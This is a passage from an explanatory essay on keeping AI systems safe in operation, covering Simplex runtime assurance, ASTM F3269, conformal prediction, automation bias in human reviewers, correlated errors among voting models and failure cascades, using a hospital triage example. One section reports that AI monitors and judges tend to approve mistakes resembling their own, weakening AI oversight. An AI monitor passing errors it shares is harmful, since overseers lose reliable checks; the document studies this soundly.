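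With this design, engineers have to verify only the monitor, the switch and the backup. They don't have to repeat that work whenever they retrain the AI, so Simplex avoids much of the testing problem that Littlewood and Strigini described.

The unverified controller can also be a person. In May 2016, a student pilot in an American F-16 passed out during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft dropped from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic ground collision avoidance system then rolled the wings level and pulled up, recovering the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. Hobbs and colleagues describe this system as runtime assurance, their general term for mechanisms that check a controller during operation and override it if necessary.

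ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), numbered F3269-21, sets requirements based on the Simplex design. ASTM wrote it mainly for unmanned aircraft containing functions, including machine learning, that developers cannot certify by the usual methods. The standard adds an input manager, which checks incoming data before the monitor and backup use them.

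The designer sets two limits. The outer limit, called the predefined bounds, marks where the aircraft stops being safe. At the inner limit, called the trigger threshold, the monitor switches to the backup. In the recovery region between them, the backup can bring the aircraft back or at least hold it within the outer limit. If the aircraft crosses the outer limit, the runtime assurance system has failed.

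The monitor and backup must be as trustworthy as the job requires. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, members of the working group, explain in their account, *ASTM F3269*, that if the AI's function needs the highest level of development assurance, so do the components that limit it. ASTM also advises designers not to use runtime assurance to make up for a badly designed AI function.

### What must be true of the switch

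ASTM defines a system's coverage as the set of operating points where at least one monitor and at least one backup both work, and forbids use of the system outside it. Suppose a drone's monitor works at heights of up to 120 metres and in winds of up to 15 metres per second, while its backup works at any height but only in winds of up to 10 metres per second. The drone may then fly only at heights of up to 120 metres and in winds of up to 10 metres per second.

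Read literally, ASTM's formula counts a point as covered if any monitor works there, even one that detects only low battery voltage. Nagarajan and colleagues describe a stricter condition, in which the monitor must be able to detect the function's misbehaviour and trigger a suitable backup.

The switch must also act while recovery is still possible. ASTM requires designers to account for the whole sequence, from sensor reading to completed recovery. The car in the pedestrian safety case needed about 19 metres to stop from 50 km/h, including 7 metres travelled before the brakes took effect. If its monitor checks for danger ten times a second, waiting for the next check can add as much as 1.4 metres, bringing the total to about 20.5 metres.

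If engineers set the threshold at 12 metres because that is roughly the braking distance, the car could still hit an obstacle at about 42 km/h even if the monitor triggers as designed. These figures also assume a dry road. Hobbs and colleagues warn that a guarantee becomes invalid when the real system differs significantly from the model used to derive the guarantee.

The backup must be ready at the moment of the switch and have trustworthy data, and ASTM makes both mandatory. However, its list of requirements only recommends an important warning, that the backup "should" inform the monitor when it cannot produce an output. In triage, a rule table that used breathing rate would receive the same false breathing rates of 16 as the model, so switching to it might not help.

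Finally, the switch must not act so often that people disable it. During the development of the F-16 system, one pilot said that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably lead pilots to turn it off. The developers therefore put doing no harm first, not interfering second and preventing collisions third. They also measured when pilots felt they had to pull up, and set the system to act only when less than 1.5 seconds remained before recovery became impossible.

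If the monitor returns control to the AI as soon as the danger passes, the system may switch rapidly between the AI and its backup. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) says that in traditional Simplex, the backup stays in control permanently. The paper's own version can return control, and it retrains the AI during operation to correct the behaviour that caused the switch. That retraining could conflict with TR 5469, which does not allow learning in operation at usage level C, the likely level for an AI controller that relies on a backup.

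Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, proved that checks during operation can replace the traditional advance verification of the backup. In one case study, groups of simulated F-16s avoided collisions even though their neural network controllers occasionally issued unsafe commands.

A harder limitation is that the monitor depends on what the system perceives. Zheng and colleagues point out that if the perception software misses a pedestrian, later reasoning can be formally correct but based on a false picture of the surroundings. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) tries to address this by applying the design to perception and letting the learned and safety components work together.

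### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Simplex works best when engineers can define the danger with an equation. Nobody has such an equation for the dangers facing an emergency patient, so a triage system has to rely more on signs that the model is operating outside the conditions it was trained for.

One way to detect likely errors in operation is to measure how far each new input lies from the training data. Another is to estimate the model's uncertainty, for example by training several versions and checking how much their answers differ. TR 5469 cautions that classifiers often fail silently, giving wrong answers with high confidence.

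A model's low confidence can still help identify its errors. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) describes 122 test items that were referred to people because an AI model had low confidence in its answers. The model was wrong on 76 of them (62%). The other 46 referrals were unnecessary because the model was already right. These figures do not show how many errors the model made with high confidence, which such a referral rule misses.

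Some failures can't be detected from any single input. After the overnight update, each false record looks like a normal patient's, and only a comparison across patients reveals the change. Suppose nurses normally leave the breathing rate blank for 15% of patients. After the update the field is never blank, so software could raise an alarm after a long run of records with the field completed.

| Completed fields in a row before an alarm | Time to detect the update | False alarms in normal operation |
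|---|---|---|
| 29 | About 3 hours | About one every 3 days |
| 60 | 6 hours | About one every 16 months |

The calculation assumes that blanks occur independently. If one nurse always counts breaths, false alarms will cluster in that nurse's shifts, but this monitor would still not need AI.

### Abstention and conformal prediction

When a model's answer is too uncertain, the software can abstain, which means it withholds the answer and refers the case to a person. The developer has to decide how much uncertainty to allow, and conformal prediction is a way to set that threshold from data. It replaces the single answer with a set that contains the right answer at a chosen rate.

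Suppose the developer accepts a 10% chance that the set omits the correct urgency score, and has 99 calibration cases. These are patients whose correct scores are known and who were not in the training data.

1. For each calibration case, the developer calculates how badly the model did: 1 minus the probability it gave to the correct answer. A probability of 0.9 gives a low error score of 0.1.
2. The developer sorts the 99 error scores from smallest to largest.
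3. The position to use is (99 + 1) × (1 − 0.10) = 90, so the threshold is the 90th smallest error score. Suppose it is 0.72.
4. For a new patient, the set includes every urgency level whose error score would be 0.72 or less, which means every level to which the model gives a probability of at least 0.28.

If the model gives level 2 a probability of 0.81, the set contains only level 2 and the software can show that level. If it gives 0.45 to level 2 and 0.35 to level 3, the set contains both and the software refers the case to a nurse. If it gives each of the five levels 0.20, the set is empty, which is also a reason to refer the case to a nurse.

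The method works because the new patient brings the number of cases to 100. If the new case is no different in kind from the other 99, its error score is equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st to 100th, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. When it is, the set includes the right answer. This holds however good or bad the model is, although a bad model will produce larger sets and more referrals.

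The guarantee depends on exchangeability, which means that reordering the 100 cases would not change their joint probability. Distribution shift violates this assumption, so if the developer calibrated the model before the records update, the 90% guarantee no longer applies to patients who arrive afterwards, and the software does not indicate this. It may even abstain less often, because false normal values make the model more confident.

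The guarantee is also an average over all patients, so it may not hold for the most serious cases. In a group of 1,000 patients with 50 emergencies, the sets could miss the right score for all 50 and still meet the 10% target. The developer can calibrate separately on emergencies, but collecting 99 of them takes about 2,000 patients. The guarantee is an average over possible calibration samples too, so with only 99 cases, the actual miss rate for a particular system will usually be between 5% and 16%. For a 1% target, the developer would have to use the largest of the 99 scores, and stricter targets need more cases.

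### What a referral step leaves behind

Suppose an AI system makes 10,000 decisions, of which 200 are serious errors and the rest are correct. A monitor flags some of the 10,000 decisions for human review.

| | Serious errors | Correct decisions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 160 | 490 | 650 |
| Not flagged | 40 | 9,310 | 9,350 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

The monitor flags 160 of the 200 serious errors (80%) and only 5% of the correct decisions. If reviewers fix 70% of the flagged errors, they correct 112 and leave 48. Together with the 40 errors that the monitor missed, 88 serious errors remain. The two checks combined therefore remove only 56% of the errors, even though each seems fairly strong on its own.

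In general, the number left is

E(1 − dr)

where E is the number of errors, d the share that the monitor flags and r the share of flagged errors that reviewers fix. Perfect reviewers would still leave 40 errors, and a perfect monitor would leave 60.

*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated errors in US food aid payments and also found that weaker detection and weaker correction had similar effects. The simulation assumed that AI flagged 80% of detectable errors and reviewers corrected 80% of those. When either figure fell to 60%, reviewing only flagged cases brought 17 jurisdictions to the target error rate. Adding ordinary review of other cases, which can find errors the AI missed, raised this to 25 when the AI was weaker and 24 when the reviewers were weaker.

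The formula leaves out mistakes that reviewers introduce. Three-quarters of the flagged decisions in the example were correct, and if reviewers wrongly changed 2% of those, they would add about 10 errors. Reviewers who see this many false alarms may also start to dismiss flags. The 40 missed errors are hard to find because a random sample of 500 unflagged decisions would contain about two of them.

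### Whether reviewers catch AI errors

The 70% in this example is optimistic compared with some recent results. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) had 36 programmers complete tasks with an AI coding agent. In some tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that passed the automatic checks. The programmers found and fixed 28 of 71 these defects (39%). In 79% of the cases they missed, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. If the reviewers in the referral example fixed only 39% of flagged errors, about 137 of the 200 would remain.

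That comparison is probably too harsh, because nothing had flagged those defects. Participants easily spotted faulty code when a check failed and a comment pointed out the problem. Showing a nurse which field looks suspicious may therefore work much better than a general warning to be careful.

Automation bias can be strong even among experts. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were right, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced. The AI was simulated and wrong unusually often, so these figures are not estimates of error rates in real clinics.

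Training in AI may not prevent automation bias. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan. According to the newsletter AI-Rx, physicians whose AI suggestions contained deliberate errors in three of six cases averaged 73.3% accuracy, compared with 84.9% for those given error-free suggestions. The newsletter reports this as a 14-point drop, but the averages differ by 11.6 points. The comparison group also received correct advice in those three cases, so some of the gap may reflect missing help rather than harm from bad advice.

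Other studies found weaker effects. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. The evidence for the bias was weaker when experts did tasks from their own work, perhaps because paid online participants have little reason to check carefully. The mammography result doesn't fit this pattern. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), which compared a sample from West Point with one from the general public, participants switched from their own answer to incorrect AI advice in only 9.0% of cases in one sample and 3.9% in the other.

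A real-world trial, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, found no detectable difference between the notes of doctors who had a chatbot's help and the notes of doctors who did not. This is evidence that the doctors didn't copy the chatbot's output wholesale, but it doesn't show whether they would have caught a serious error.

#### What helps people notice

Feedback makes a large difference to how often people accept wrong answers from an AI assistant. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which people answered reasoning questions, discussed some of them with an AI assistant and could then change their answers. When participants learned the right answer after each conversation, an assistant that was always wrong persuaded them 21% of the time, and one that was always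 right 67%. Without feedback, the always-wrong assistant persuaded them 48% of the time, compared with 38% for the always-right one.

The questions were so hard that students in a preliminary test did no better than guessing, so trained reviewers might be better at resisting bad advice. But many reviewers work without feedback. For example, a triage nurse may never learn that a patient given a score of 4 had sepsis unless the hospital reports outcomes to the people who made the decisions.

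A recent failure also helps reviewers catch errors, though perhaps not for long. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, programmers caught 12 of the 24 hidden defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. These numbers are small, but they suggest that an occasional planted error would not keep reviewers alert all day.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 participants were less likely to correct wrong AI suggestions when doing so took extra work. Software encourages nurses to accept its scores if they can do so with one click but must write a paragraph to change one.

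Giving people more information doesn't necessarily make them more accurate. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) built a display that listed a task's requirements and the assumptions an AI agent had made. People who used it found errors faster and felt more confident, but were not meaningfully more accurate. In the study of 122 low-confidence items, showing people the model's top two answers raised their accuracy by 17 percentage points when the model was right. When the model was wrong, the gain was 5 points, which was not statistically significant.

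A hospital that relies on human review should therefore measure r in its own setting, for instance by adding known errors to a sample of test records. The number of cases that nurses review is only a measure of their workload.

### Graceful degradation, rollback and recovery time

Graceful degradation means losing functions in a planned order instead of all at once. A triage system could first switch to a model trained without breathing rates, then to the rule table and finally to paper. ASTM distinguishes backups that only keep a system safe from those that also preserve some of its function. Software engineers use circuit breakers between services for a similar purpose. Staff need to practise each reduced mode, because a paper protocol that nobody has used for years may fail when it is needed.

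Rollback means restoring an earlier version that worked. In the triage case, restoring an earlier version of the model wouldn't help, because the model never changed. The hospital has to roll back the records software, so it needs a log of changes to everything that supplies the model with data. Rollback doesn't remove the false 16s already saved in patients' records. Unless the software marked the values it filled in, nobody can tell them from real counts, and they could enter the next model's training data.

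Recovery time, the most obvious measure of resilience, depends on when timing begins. The updated triage model misses 18 more emergencies per 1,000 patients than the original, or 0.18 more an hour at 10 patients an hour. If the paper protocol misses 2 more per 1,000 than the original model, that is 0.02 more an hour.

| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Time until staff notice the fault | 6 hours | 1 week |
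| Time on paper before full service returns | 10 hours | 10 minutes |
| Extra missed emergencies | 1.3 | 30 |

Hospital B recovers 60 times faster once it knows about the problem, but misses over 20 times as many extra emergencies. A recovery target should therefore count from the start of the fault. Even a week of working on paper would add only about 3 missed emergencies, so Hospital B would have missed far fewer by switching to paper early, even if it then repaired the system slowly.

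### When stopping is dangerous

Cutting the power is a good backup for a factory saw but a poor one for an aircraft, which has to keep flying to stay safe. Hobbs and colleagues explain that a fixed-wing aircraft can wait in a safe holding circle, and a spacecraft can move to a safe orbit. The circle is safe only while the fuel lasts, so the aircraft also needs a way to land.

The safe action can change from one minute to the next. The F-16's collision avoidance system must not pull up during landing or aerial refuelling, when a sudden manoeuvre could cause a crash. A self-driving car can usually stop safely if its sensors fail, but not on a railway crossing.

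Medical devices raise the same problem. Phan and colleagues tested their design on a controller for an artificial pancreas, a device that supplies insulin automatically. Too much insulin can kill within hours, but a patient who depends on the device can't go long without insulin either. So the backup must keep delivering a suitable dose, and engineers must verify it as an active treatment.

In triage, withholding a score is safe only if someone is free to assess the patient. If the software abstains for 5% of patients on a normal day, nurses can probably cope. During a major accident, unusual injuries could raise that to 40% just when nurses have the least time. The hospital should therefore set a limit on referrals, based on how many staff can handle, and decide in advance what happens beyond it. It could treat every unscored patient as urgent, but if 40% of arrivals were unscored, the most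 urgent patients would again wait in a long queue.

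## When redundant models fail together

If nurses are too busy to check doubtful scores, a hospital could let several models vote, as TR 5469 suggests. Voting is one form of the redundancy mentioned in Article 15 of the AI Act. Redundancy has worked well for hardware because three pumps rarely wear out on the same day. But the value of a vote among models depends on how often they are wrong about the same patient for the same reason.

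### The arithmetic of a vote

Suppose three triage models each decide whether a patient is an emergency, and each is wrong with probability p. The majority is wrong if exactly two models are wrong or if all three are:

3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 3p² − 2p³

With p = 5% and independent errors, the vote is wrong about 0.7% of the time, a seventh of the rate for one model.

Now suppose that a fifth of each model's errors have a cause that affects all three, such as wrong labels in the records they all learned from. All three are then wrong together in 1% of cases, and each makes its own separate errors in another 4%:

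0.01 + 3(0.04)² − 2(0.04)³ ≈ 1.5%

The vote's error rate has doubled, although no single model has become less accurate.

Safety engineers use the same split for hardware. A common-cause failure is the failure of several components from one shared cause, and the beta factor, β, is the share of a component's failures that are of this kind. For a two-out-of-three vote with a small p, the system fails with a probability of roughly

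βp + 3[(1 − β)p]²

Adding more models does not reduce βp, so with β = 0.2 a vote will always fail at least one-fifth as often as a single model. This limit matters most when the individual models are already reliable. At p = 0.1%, the vote would fail about 3 times per million decisions if failures were independent, but with β = 0.2 it fails about 200 times.

An annex to IEC 61508 gives engineers a checklist for estimating β for hardware, which covers factors such as physical separation. The checklist is little help with three models trained on the same records, so developers have to find out by experiment how often their models fail together.

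### Twenty-seven programs for one problem

Software engineers faced this question long before they had redundant models. In N-version programming, N teams each write a program from the same specification without consulting one another, and the system takes a majority vote on the outputs. Advocates expected the teams' mistakes to be largely unrelated. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested that expectation in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986).

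Students at the University of Virginia wrote nine programs, and students at the University of California, Irvine, wrote 18. Each program read simulated radar echoes and decided whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Each had to pass a different set of 200 random acceptance tests, so that the tests wouldn't filter out shared faults. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random cases and compared the results with those of a 28th program, which had already been through several million tests.

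Individually, the programs were reliable. Six never failed, the average failure rate was 0.07%, and the worst program failed in just under 1% of cases. But two or more programs failed together in 1,255 cases, including two in which eight failed. Independent failures at the programs' individual rates would have produced about 126 cases with multiple failures. The gap is about 100 standard deviations, so Knight and Leveson rejected the assumption that failures were independent.

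Programs from different universities also failed together, so attending the same university doesn't explain the overlap. One Virginia program failed 2,297 times and one Irvine program failed 936 times. If their failures had been independent, they would have failed together about twice, but they did so 325 times.

The authors also did not blame the specification, which an earlier experiment had helped them clean up. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not with a computer's limited precision. When checking whether three points lie on a line, more than one programmer accounted for an angle of zero but forgot that the angle can also be 180 degrees. About half of the faults involved two or more programs.

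Voting still helped a lot. The average three-program system failed in about 40 cases per million, compared with 700 for the average single program. If the programs had failed independently, the three-program figure would have been about one. However, some of the three-program systems were less reliable than some single programs (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001, *Modelling software design diversity*), so a good average doesn't show that a particular system is reliable.

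### The dispute over the experiment

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and several of his former students criticised the experiment for years. Knight and Leveson quote their main objections in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The critics considered the student programmers' methods casual, the problem too small to allow much diversity, and 200 acceptance tests too few. They also cited their own experiment with six programs, in which a stricter method had produced very few identical faults.

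Knight and Leveson answered that their programs had failed less often than those in the UCLA experiments with published failure rates. They also objected that the critics had counted identical faults without testing whether failures were independent. Different faults can make two programs fail on the same input, and a vote depends only on the outputs. The UCLA specification ran to 64 pages and prescribed algorithms, which left programmers less room for diversity than Knight and Leveson's six-page specification did.

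A later NASA experiment with 20 programs supports them. According to the reply, the group that analysed it, which included one of the critics, John Kelly, also found that failures were not independent. The group's paper is *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*.

The critics had a better argument about what counts as a failure. Knight and Leveson counted a three-program system as failed whenever two programs were wrong, even if their wrong answers differed. The critics objected that three different answers would at least reveal a problem. In a railway system around Gothenburg, for example, signals turn red when two programs disagree. Knight and Leveson replied that a system that gives no answer has also failed. Which view is right depends on whether the system can stop safely, as a train usually can and an aircraft cannot. The distinction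 disappears in a yes-or-no decision, because two wrong answers are always the same.

Much of the dispute concerned claims that Knight and Leveson had not made. They concluded only that independence did not hold for their problem, and that reliability calculations that assume independence could be too optimistic. They accepted that the result might not extend to other programs. Their experiment does not show whether a company gets more safety from building a second version of a program or from spending the same money on testing the first.

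### Why separate teams make the same mistakes

Two NASA researchers had already published an explanation. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, started from the idea that some inputs are harder than others. Let θ(x) be the probability that a randomly chosen team's program fails on input x. If two teams work separately, the probability that both fail on that input is θ(x)². Averaged over all inputs, it is

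E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

If failures were independent, the probability of a joint failure would be only (E[θ])². The actual probability is higher by the variance of θ, which is positive unless every input is equally difficult. So even when teams share nothing, their systems will fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent.

For triage, suppose 90% of patients are easy cases and each model misjudges 2% of them, while the other 10% are hard cases and each model misjudges 32% of them. Each model's average error rate is still 5%.

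| | If errors were independent | With easy and hard patients |
|---|---|---|
| Two models both wrong | 0.25% | 1.06% |
| Two-out-of-three vote wrong | 0.7% | 2.5% |

In this example, the vote only halves the error rate of a single model. If a group of patients is so hard that each model is wrong more than half the time, voting raises the error rate. When each model is wrong 60% of the time, the majority is wrong about 65% of the time. Eckhardt and Lee found that in some conditions adding more versions eventually makes the system less reliable.

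They also calculated how many extra versions uneven difficulty could require. If programs that each fail twice in 10,000 runs failed independently, five versions would bring the failure rate below one in a billion. With the spread of difficulty they assumed, it would take 17. They chose that spread for illustration, because nobody had measured a real one.

Eckhardt and Lee doubted that a single correlation figure could describe errors whose overlap changes from input to input. The same doubt applies to β, because a value estimated in an ordinary week at the hospital could be much too low on a day with many unusual patients.

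### Forcing teams to differ

Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, gave a more hopeful answer. Developers can force diversity by making teams use different methods, such as different programming languages or ways of testing. Each method then has its own difficulty function, and the probability that both versions fail becomes

E[θ_A θ_B] = E[θ_A] E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

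Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative. If cases that are hard for method A tend to be easy for method B, the two fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent. In the triage example, suppose that a different tenth of patients is hard for model B. Each model still has an error rate of 5%, but both are wrong in only 0.16% of cases, compared with 0.25% under independence.

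Nobody can count on this in a real project. Littlewood and colleagues report that the covariance was positive in data from Knight and Leveson's experiment and negative in another, rather contrived, data set. Even so, if the two methods are equally good on average, using both is at least as good as using one method twice, provided one correct version is enough for the system to work.

That proviso excludes majority voting. For two-out-of-three systems, Littlewood and Miller found no simple rule for the best mix of methods, and a mixture can be worse than using one method three times. Pairs can also get worse when the second model is very different from the first but much less accurate.

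### Correlated errors between AI models

Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes that AI has made programs so cheap to write that people are again experimenting with writing many versions of a program from one specification. Others use AI models as the versions, assuming that models from different companies make different mistakes.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, using two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. They checked how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong.

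| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

More accurate models agreed more on their errors, even after the researchers controlled for shared developers and architectures. On Helm, sharing a developer added about 2 percentage points to the agreement, while one standard deviation of extra accuracy in either model added more than 5. On Hugging Face, sharing a developer or an architecture added about 7 points each. Buying models from two companies may not prevent shared errors. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between them.

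Random choice is a low baseline, as Kim and colleagues acknowledge, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. Part of the agreement may therefore come from the questions rather than from anything the models have in common. Either way, a tempting wrong answer can win a majority vote.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, corrected for another complication. Two very accurate models agree on most questions simply because both are right. Their measure, CAPA, removes the agreement that accuracy alone would produce:

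κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

For example, two models that are each right on 90% of yes-or-no questions would agree on 82% of them if their errors were independent. If they actually agree on 91%, κ is 0.09 / 0.18, or 0.5. A κ of 0 means the models agree no more often than independent models would, and 1 is the maximum. The full measure also uses the probabilities the models give to each answer.

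In a comparison of 130 models, more capable models made more similar mistakes, even though each pair came from different developers. Harder questions explained little of the trend. A preliminary analysis also suggested that switching to a different architecture might add little diversity.

Shared mistakes are also a problem for AI monitors, because a monitor will tend to approve mistakes it would make itself. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge free-text answers from 39 models without seeing the correct answers. The judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. One judge from the Qwen family marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a larger Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the questions (51% against 41%).

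#### What votes achieved in 2026

Later results show how much shared errors can limit the benefit of voting. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model reached 90.5%. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but models that were wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. The comparison is a little unfair to voting, because the 15 included weaker models and a buyer may not know in advance which one is best.

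*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models in Fermi Estimation* (2026) examined rough numerical estimates by 15 small models. Random variation between repeated answers was practically independent, so averaging removes it. But the models' typical errors on each question had an average correlation of 0.83, or about 0.65 on measures less distorted by extreme questions. Models from the same family were not clearly more alike than others.

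A formula in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) shows what such a correlation does. If k equally good models have errors with variance σ² and correlation ρ, the mean squared error of their average is

σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/k)

With ρ = 0.65, no number of models can reduce the error by more than 35%.

Majority votes have a similar floor on their error rate. In a common statistical model, each case has a hidden difficulty that all the models share, and each model adds its own random variation. If half of the total variation is shared and each model is wrong 5% of the time, the majority vote will be wrong in 1% of cases even with an unlimited number of models. With three independent models, it would be wrong in 0.7%.

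In *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, Li and Hai (2026) applied a version of this model to 174,384 yes-or-no votes by 28 language models. They estimated its parameters on half of the items and predicted the losses from wrong decisions on the other half. The model explained 97% of the variation in those losses when it allowed for shared errors, and 84% when it did not.

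They also found that shared errors can change how many votes a decision should require. A simple majority treats misses and false alarms alike, but a triage system could call a doctor whenever any one of three models raises an alarm. If each model missed 5% of emergencies and wrongly flagged 5% of other patients, and their errors were independent, this rule would miss about one emergency in 8,000 but wrongly flag 14% of other patients. If the models share errors, the rule will miss more emergencies and raise fewer false alarms than a hospital that assumed independence would expect.

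### When everyone uses the same model

Shared errors also matter outside voting systems. In an algorithmic monoculture, many organisations rely on the same model. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan, 2021) analyses the effect on hiring. If every employer screens applicants with the same model, anyone it wrongly rejects is rejected everywhere. Employers lose as well, because no competitor judges applicants differently and brings a good candidate back into the market.

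Kim and colleagues simulated hiring with 20 language models and real CVs and job descriptions. Each firm interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms chose at random, only about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. If all the firms used the same model, 75% would get none. When the firms used different models, about 20% still got none. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable for every job, so the 20% isn't an error rate.

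Monoculture helped some applicants in the simulation. If each firm has one vacancy and moves down its list when a candidate declines, roughly as many people get jobs with a shared ranking as without one. The successful applicants receive more offers and get jobs they like better. Sending many applications also gives less of an advantage. Sending 30 applications instead of one made a match about seven times as likely with random selection, but only twice as likely when all firms used the same model.

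Employers did worst at finding the best applicants when they all used the same randomly chosen model. They did best with the newest model from each of five companies, even though these models shared more errors than randomly chosen ones did. More accurate models can therefore be the better choice even if they are somewhat less diverse.

These benefits depend on firms competing for people. If one hospital wrongly sends a patient home, that patient gains nothing from another patient's wider choice, and a second hospital using the same model will probably repeat the mistake. Separate audits could find an acceptable error rate at each hospital without revealing that both make errors on the same patients. Kim and colleagues note that New York City already requires audits of hiring algorithms, but that few researchers have studied errors across firms.

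### Making channels different

Engineers call each separate path from input to decision a channel. A second channel makes a system more reliable only to the extent that its causes of error differ from those of the first.

| What differs | Errors it can separate | What the channels may still share |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Gaps or wrong labels in one hospital's records | A mistaken guideline that every hospital followed |
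| Architecture or supplier | Defects in one company's software | Public training data and the same hard cases |
| Sensors | A false or missing reading | Mistakes in how developers interpret readings |
| Non-AI channel | Errors learned in training | Input fields and the specification |

The evidence is weakest for changing only the architecture or supplier, because unrelated language models often make the same mistakes. Separate sensors and a channel without AI remove more of the possible shared causes of failure. Aircraft, for example, measure speed and altitude with instruments based on different physical principles. But Littlewood and colleagues warn that different sensors don't guarantee independent failures, because developers can make the same mistake in the software that processes both signals.

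Keeping teams apart can also make mistakes in the requirements harder to catch. Boeing decided against diverse software for the 777 because isolating the teams would have restricted the conversations between software and system engineers that catch these mistakes. Airbus used diverse software on the A320, A330 and A340. Both companies used more than one type of processor. By 2001, nobody had reported a catastrophic failure caused by a software design fault in the safety-critical systems that used diverse software, although these records can't show how much diversity contributed.

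A cheaper option is to give identical software slightly different inputs. In one fault-tolerant computer system, two loosely synchronised copies of the same software survived 82% of software failures, because many faults appeared only in particular internal states. Repeating a failed calculation with a slightly changed input was less dependable, with the program failing again between 0% and 99% of the time, depending on the fault. Rewording a prompt might likewise correct a language model's random error, but it is less likely to correct a falsehood the model has learned.

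### Measuring the overlap

To measure how much two channels' errors overlap, developers can run both on the same labelled cases and count joint errors. Suppose two triage models are each wrong on 250 of 5,000 patients. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on about 12 or 13 patients. If the developers find 60 joint errors, then when one model is wrong, the other is also wrong 24% of the time, and κ is 0.2.

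*Hidden Clones* (2026) uses a formula that turns such a correlation into an effective number of independent votes:

n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

Three models with ρ = 0.2 count as about 2.1 independent votes, while ten models with ρ = 0.8 count as about 1.2. A large family of similar models can therefore dominate a vote while adding very little information.

The test cases need correct labels. Some developers have instead compared the outputs of two versions of a program and treated agreement as proof that both were right, which hides the errors that redundancy is supposed to catch. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) cautions that a failure measure restricted to questions that every model gets wrong doesn't show whether the group answers more questions correctly. Developers therefore have to report the error rate of the complete voting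 system as well as the overlap in failures, with a separate error rate for emergencies.

Testing models on ordinary records can miss a common cause of failure that lies outside the models. Three triage models from different suppliers might make few of the same errors on last year's patients, yet all fail after an overnight update corrupts the breathing-rate field they share. Before relying on the models' combined vote, the hospital should corrupt each shared input, for example by replacing blank breathing rates with 16, and count how many models fail. Corrupting the breathing rate would not affect a rule based only on heart rate and temperature, or a nurse who looks at the patient.

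## How failures spread through connected systems

When three triage models read the same corrupted field, they fail together because they share a cause. Failures can also spread in a cascade, where the failure of one component makes others fail in turn, including components that had nothing wrong with them. The size of a cascade depends on how the components are linked as well as how reliable each one is.

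### How many failures one failure causes

The simplest description of a cascade is the branching model, which researchers also use for epidemics. Suppose each failure causes R further failures on average. The first failure causes R others, these cause R² more, and so on. As long as R is below 1, the expected total is

1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1 / (1 − R)

An R of 0.5 gives an expected total of 2 failures, 0.9 gives 10 and 0.99 gives 100. A system close to the limit is very sensitive to small changes, since raising R by a tenth, from 0.9 to 0.99, makes the average cascade ten times as large.

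Individual cascades can differ widely from the average. If the number of further failures each failure causes follows a Poisson distribution, the usual choice for independent rare events, about 37% of cascades at R = 0.99 end with the first failure, while a few involve thousands of components. When R is above 1, a cascade can grow until it runs out of components, but at R = 1.5 about 42% of cascades still die out by chance. A company that has had one or two small incidents therefore can't conclude that its R is below 1.

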